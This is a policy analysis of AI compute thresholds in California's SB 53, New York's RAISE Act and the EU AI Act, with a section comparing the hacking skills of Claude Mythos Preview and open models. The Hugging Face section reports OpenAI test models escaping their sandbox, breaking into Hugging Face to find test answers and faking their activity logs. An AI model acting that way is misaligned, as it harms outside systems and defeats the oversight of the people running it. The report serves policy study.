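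| Measure | Compute line | Money test | Who could change the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | none | Commerce Department | revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | training cost above $100 million | state agency, from 2027 | vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million, for the main duties | legislature only | in force since January 2026 |

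### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) notes that the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This makes the threshold somewhat more durable, because developers now use a growing share of their compute for those later stages.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, sets out two levels of duty. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a short report with each release, covering details such as the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities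 within 24 hours.

The heavier duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

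Legislators had softened the bill shortly before they passed it. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

Only an annual review remains. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. The department can only advise, so the legislature has to pass another law to change the threshold. The legislature seems to have expected that it might need to, since the text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's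 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act originally had a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, reports that New York dropped both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. Dropping the cost test helped by removing a threshold that would have risen every year, but dropping the distillation clause weakened the law, because distillation is one of the main ways to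 build a capable model with little compute.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

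The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

Both companies told the public, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's Attorney General announced an investigation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, had asked the state to strengthen it.

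"Threshold" could mean the severity of the incident or the compute used to train the models, and sources disagree about which caused the gap. KQED attributes it to the law's definition of an incident. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that, according to California's review, the compute threshold was responsible.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident strongly supports KQED's position. It lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. An autonomous cyberattack is a type of event that can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but nobody has reported injuries or damage near the scale the law requires. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to actual harm in the final amendments.

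The fourth kind, which doesn't require injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts safety evaluations, as KQED points out, but only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. A regulator could plausibly argue that this was reportable deception, though OpenAI could answer that it did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

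That argument matters only if OpenAI's models used more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving its frontier models but only encourages it to report those involving smaller ones, so below that threshold no definition of an incident would have made a report compulsory. McCandlish's explanation and KQED's are therefore compatible.

McCandlish is referring to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review that a state agency prepared for Newsom and published in November. The recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) fit either explanation. They include wider incident reporting, which would address the definition, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold less important. However, the list does not mention lowering the threshold.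 Other official statements fit KQED's account better. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its definition of an incident might have worked better, and its audits could have found the problem earlier. But in July 2026 it would still have had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a cost test, so it would have missed the same models if they fell below that threshold.

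The state may not know which developers are above the line, because SB 53 does not require them to include a model's training compute in its release report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the leading companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If she meant compute, outside analysts disagreed. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported their estimate that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had exceeded 10^26 operations.

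### Most Claude models are below the line

Carnegie also reported in 2025 that the other major companies would probably pass the threshold soon. But in December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 was written for leading developers such as Anthropic, but it doesn't cover most of the models Anthropic releases. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a release report for those models, apply its safety framework to them or report an incident involving them, though it may choose to. The duties still apply to any larger model it has trained.

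The disclosure is limited as evidence. Anthropic wants a lower threshold, so it has a reason to publicise the fact, although doing so also shows that its own products fall outside the law. "Most" could still mean that its largest models are above 10^26. A developer's yearly releases also normally include small models that nobody would expect to use as much compute as the flagship. A list of models with the compute used for each would show much more clearly how many dangerous ones the threshold misses.

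Still, one would expect this as compute requirements fall, if developers respond partly by training models with less compute and not only by training stronger ones.

Carnegie also gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which were below the 10^26 threshold in 2025 even though a US government testing centre had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. The law had this gap from the beginning, so it did not result from any later fall in the compute required.

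### A line at 10^25 and the objection to it

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, as the European Union already does. The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, opposes it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of his October post. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

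Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that developers of weaker systems would have to follow rules meant for the strongest ones, and that large companies could absorb the expense more easily than smaller rivals.

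Anthropic argues for a lower threshold because models that deserve scrutiny now take less compute, so the current one misses some of them. Sacks argues that the threshold includes models that don't need scrutiny. Any fixed threshold can have both problems at the same time.

The rates from earlier sections show how far Anthropic's proposal would restore the law's original reach. Suppose the October 2023 threshold was meant to cover any model as capable as 10^26 operations could then produce. By December 2026, the equivalent threshold would be lower by as much as the compute needed for that capability had fallen.

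| Yearly fall in compute requirement | Equivalent of the 2023 line in December 2026 | Time for a new line to become ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 8 × 10^22 | 1 year |

A threshold of 10^25 operations would restore the original coverage if the compute needed for a given capability had fallen about 2.1-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the plausible range. If it had fallen 3-fold a year, the threshold would have to be about as low as the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The equivalent threshold in the last row is probably too low, because the decline should slow as a capability gets older. Even so, Anthropic's number is not especially strict by this standard, and it would need replacing within a few years.

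The number does look low when compared, as Sacks compares it, with the compute used for the leading models. McCandlish's disclosure weakens this objection somewhat. If most Claude models use less than 10^26 operations, then 10^27 is the scale of the largest training runs and a poor guide to how much compute a strong model needs. A model trained with ten times the compute of the proposed line may be one of the better ones on the market.

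Sacks's argument is stronger on who will eventually be able to cross the threshold. CNAS estimates that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $15 million in 2024 and projects that it will cost about $3 million in 2029, which many start-ups could afford. Whether that is a serious problem depends on what the law would require of them. SB 53's short release report would cost a small developer very little, and a developer that already publishes the same facts in a model card has complied. An annual audit or a full safety framework would be a much heavier burden. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups, but also a small company that had built a dangerous model.

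Anthropic and Sacks both have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic already does much of what such a law would require, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor. Sacks invests in start-ups. Neither fact shows how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 operations can be, which a legislature would most need to find out.

### Other ways to decide which models to cover

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute is the best available first filter, because it rises with capability, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it. They said regulators should use compute thresholds only to find models worth a closer look, and then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards those models need.

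Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it is a crude measure of danger, because a first filter can err toward catching too many models. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, though this takes time and money, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be examined. The threshold should therefore be low and the first duty above it light, perhaps only a notification that includes the training compute. The American threshold of 10^26 operations has become too high for this role, if the aim is to find models that need a closer look before they cause harm.

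A lower threshold would still miss some models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes new capabilities come mainly from larger pre-training runs, and that recent models have undermined this assumption. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by counting compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it doesn't count the compute a model uses to reason when it answers. Its definition also doesn't expressly count the teacher model's compute when a developer distils another company's model.

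Capability tests would measure the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. A model that can find and exploit serious software flaws is dangerous whether its training took 10^27 operations or 10^24, and a test of that ability would not go out of date when training required less compute. SB 53 already requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, and the November recommendations would also require independent tests throughout training and release.

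But a model can't be tested until it has had at least some training, and testing every model would cost too much. A law still needs an easily applied rule to decide who must test. A general measure, such as the limit on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders have proposed, might help decide this but would not identify a particular dangerous skill. Testing also carries risks. In July, OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters to test what they could really do, and that test led to the incident.

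Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, much as American regulators already do with banks and insurers. The duties would apply to the company's work in general, regardless of the size of any one model, so better training methods would do little to reduce coverage. Such a rule would cover the Claude models below 10^26 operations, and it could also cover risky tests and the internal use of unreleased models.

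California uses only part of this idea. How heavy a company's duties are depends on its revenue, but the duties apply only to its models above the compute threshold. Dropping the compute condition for the largest developers would fix much of the problem McCandlish disclosed, without affecting the smaller firms Sacks is concerned about.

A rule based on the developer would not deal with the spread of capabilities to small companies, foreign developers or groups with no revenue. Such rules are strongest where the newest dangers appear first, but they become less useful once a capability is widespread. A sensible law would probably cover the largest developers whatever compute they used, and keep a low compute threshold to find powerful models from other developers.

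Someone would still have to update that filter. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California during the drafting of the 2025 policy report that thresholds could become too broad, too narrow or both at once. It predicted that legislators would leave out a way to update them unless somebody pushed for one. This happened with SB 53, when the Attorney General lost the power to update the threshold. An automatic formula would avoid the delay, but nobody knows how fast the compute requirement falls each year well enough to write one, since defensible estimates range from 2-fold to 50-fold. An agency with the power to change the number each year could use new evidence, including what developers told it about their compute. To reassure small firms, the legislature could limit how far the agency could change the threshold in any one year.

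*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state will soon be able to reconsider that choice. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on the November recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due on 1 January. California's laws normally take effect at the start of the following year, so a new threshold adopted in 2027 would usually apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability is falling 10-fold a year, a threshold that was right at the time of the review would be ten times too high when it took effect.

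## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change the number without a new law. There is no public sign that it had done so by early December 2026. Some governments want a higher threshold because a growing number of models exceed the current one. However, the compute needed for a given capability is falling, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

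### How a model enters and leaves the class

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

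A model legally belongs to the class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Since this is hard to judge, the European Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the test. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies this rule. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

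A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results well below those of the leading models. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

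The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power could cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics with a base model well below the threshold.

### Whether the Commission has used its powers

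The Commission appears to have neither changed the threshold nor designated a model. The threshold in the European Union's *AI Act* was still 10^25 operations in September 2026, after amendments took effect in July. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes a November meeting of the scientific panel, the Commission mentioned its first enforcement actions but no new threshold or designation. The panel has had little time to raise an alert, since the Commission appointed its members only in June.

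The enforcement reported so far is about incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

By July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months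 (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

The Commission is supposed to adjust the threshold when necessary to account for technical change, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act is aimed at the most advanced models, and the Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. As long as the leading developers keep using more compute, an update that follows the Act's definition would raise the threshold, whereas a law meant to cover a fixed capability would need a lower one as algorithms improved.

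### Which compute counts

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Most estimates are narrower and cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
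| Training the existing weights that a developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |

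A provider can calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For many language models, it can instead estimate the total as six operations per parameter for each training token. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method.

Generating synthetic data can add substantially to the compute total. For Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of synthetic data, generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, according to an essay by Epoch AI and people from Google DeepMind. The essay also describes newer practices that are harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used models to generate whole training environments, including tools, tasks and rules for marking the results.

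### Capability that adds little to the count

When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. The Commission still counts every operation equally, but an operation used for reasoning training can now improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. After a small amount of reasoning training, o1 scored 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. Epoch AI expects that using the same compute for further pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

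Part of o1's gain came from longer reasoning when it answers, and the count leaves out this run-time compute. A user can get better results from the same weights by allowing longer reasoning, making more attempts or adding tools such as web search. A provider whose model is just below the threshold could therefore improve the model a year after release by raising its reasoning limit, without adding to the count.

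Adding run-time compute to the total wouldn't solve this. A popular model may use several orders of magnitude more compute answering users than it took to train, so the total would mostly reflect how popular the model is. Capability depends more on how much compute a model can use on one task, which the user often decides. The provider also can't know that amount before training, when the Commission wants its first estimate.

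Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^26 operations. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens of worked solutions and other text, using about two operations per parameter per token. The company keeps the better half, adds 11 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on the resulting 12 trillion tokens.

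- Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24
- Generating the teacher's text: 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 2.0 × 10^24
- Total that counts: 9.2 × 10^24

The student is below the threshold, although the company used more than ten times that much compute on the teacher. Because of the permitted error, the true total could be 1.2 × 10^25 without the company breaking the estimation rules. If the teacher's text were already public, the count would fall to 7.2 × 10^24.

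The teacher model would be covered if the company put it on the market. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it provides to others. It is unclear whether generating training data for another model meets that test. A company that distils a rival's model should count the compute used to generate that model's text, but may not know how large the model is.

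### The one-third rule

The Commission applies a separate rule to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the new version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that took more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations when the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission uses 10^23 as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

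DeepSeek's own figures show how much a company can change a model without reaching that limit. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the limit for an outsider modifying it would be a third of that, 1.1 × 10^24. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero raised the model's AIME score fivefold, but even on Epoch AI's high estimate it took about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. If another company had done this work, that company would not have counted as a provider under the compute test. The Commission could still have argued that such a large change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

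The permitted amount also grows with the original model. An outsider could add almost 10^25 operations, about three times what DeepSeek used to train V3, to a model trained with 3 × 10^25. The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model. The limit therefore reflects how much computation a modification takes, and is only a weak indicator of how dangerous the modified model is. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

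Raising or lowering the threshold would do little about most of these gaps. Epoch AI points out that regulators could lower it periodically if pre-training methods were all that improved. But developers have changed how they use compute, and nobody knows enough about how much capability each use adds to weight it properly in the total.

### More models above the line

More models also exceed the threshold each year, because developers spend more and each operation costs less. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training each year, then divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

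| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI reached a similar result for the threshold of 10^26 operations by extrapolating from models it considers notable. It expected about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

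Both forecasts assume that developers will keep scaling up training runs much as they have. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the count above that level could turn out lower than forecast. Some of the models will also never reach the EU market. Still, even the low end of the range for 10^25 is more than a hundred models, too many for all of them to be among the most advanced in the world.

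The presumption behind the EU's threshold would then be wrong for most of the models it covers. Providers could ask for exemptions, but the Commission would have to examine benchmark results and training details for each request. It would have less time for the models that most need attention, including any below the threshold that it ought to designate.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning considered replacing the fixed threshold with one that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth.

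The workload stays steady because the threshold rises with the largest run, but this also makes it lose old capabilities faster. Suppose the largest run in the world produces a dangerous capability, and the threshold that day is a tenth of that run. If the compute needed for the capability falls r-fold a year and the largest run grows g-fold, a developer can train a model with the capability below the threshold after

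t = ln(10) / ln(g × r) years

For a fixed threshold, g is 1, so the times are the same as for the American threshold. For the relative threshold, the table uses a g of 4.5 because the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

| Yearly fall in compute requirement | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 13 months |
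| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 7 months |

If the largest training runs stopped growing, the fixed and relative thresholds would cover a capability for the same length of time. At past rates of growth, the relative threshold covers it for between a third and three-fifths as long as the fixed one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the law's purpose. A relative threshold suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear first in the largest models. It may also be enough for software security, where defenders with newer models keep some advantage, but it is probably not enough for biology, where defenders may not keep one. By the time the law stops covering a model that could help someone make a pathogen, more people can also afford to train such a model.

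A relative threshold is also harder to apply. The regulator has to know the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. Companies report some of these figures to the Commission in their notifications, but Uuk reports that in November campaigners and researchers urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify them. A developer planning a run would also not know whether a rival's larger run would take its model out of the class before release. The Commission could remove that uncertainty by publishing a new numerical threshold each year, which its existing powers allow.

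The EU's rule is already partly relative, because it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced current models. In 2028 the Commission might struggle to designate a small model with the most dangerous hacking skills of 2026, because those skills may be well behind the frontier by then. It would have to argue instead that the model had an equivalent impact. The fixed threshold gives some protection against a larger model with the same skills, because the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations keeps its duties unless the Commission accepts its case for an exemption. If the Commission raises the threshold above that model's training compute to follow the frontier, the provider won't need to make that case.

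## Claude Mythos Preview: how long restricted access lasted

The most alarming hacking skills of 2026 first appeared in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

Just under five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing attack code but probably still behind on long simulated attacks. How long the restriction lasted therefore depends on which skill it was meant to contain and whom it was meant to keep out.

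### What Anthropic was holding back

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. AI models can be much better at one of these tasks than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

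The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Aisle, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model may find flaws about as well as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at this. Mythos Preview was mainly better at judging how serious a flaw was and at avoiding false alarms.

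Anthropic was therefore mostly restricting the ability to write exploits, because other models already had much of the ability to find flaws.

### April to September 2026

The programme, Project Glasswing, offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports some improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

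OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and sold access to it in the usual way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI disputed claims that GPT-5.5 had already caught up with Mythos Preview, because some of the comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview kept a good part of its lead in writing exploits.

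On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic relied on those safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using Fable 5's full hacking ability.

By late June OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. That ended Anthropic's lead over its closest rival, but DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that both companies still required organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. In July, OpenAI's models broke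 into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that such models could breach systems outside a simulation.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, and considered it dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). That put the release at about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

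GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Almost anyone can rent such a machine, and Karpathy paid about $24 an hour for one when he reproduced GPT-2.

### Measuring the open-closed lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

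AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would normally require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

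On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a mid-range Anthropic model that was seven months older.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For short tasks that both models always solved, the costs were:

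| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model compared | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

AISI ran the open models through other companies' services, so actual costs may differ. But once an open model has the skill, the price of using it is unlikely to stop even a lone attacker.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

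The Chinese company Moonshot released the next leading open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. How long an open model took to reach this capability depends heavily on what counts as reaching it. If a single success is enough, it took little more than three months from the Mythos announcement. But Kimi K3 got only to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

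Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best models gained the ability to run any code, the most serious kind of control, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

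Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, more than double its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Z.ai also pointed to CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. This benchmark tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of an old flaw in it. Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated, so a difference of less than a point means very little. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

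CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's study followed on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The main result was that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but no obvious interest in showing that its own lead had disappeared.

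Irregular, a company that assesses AI systems for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of all its runs on Irregular's benchmark of end-to-end attacks, which is a stricter measure than completing a scenario at least once. If the two sets of scenarios are about equally hard, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos Preview on long attacks.

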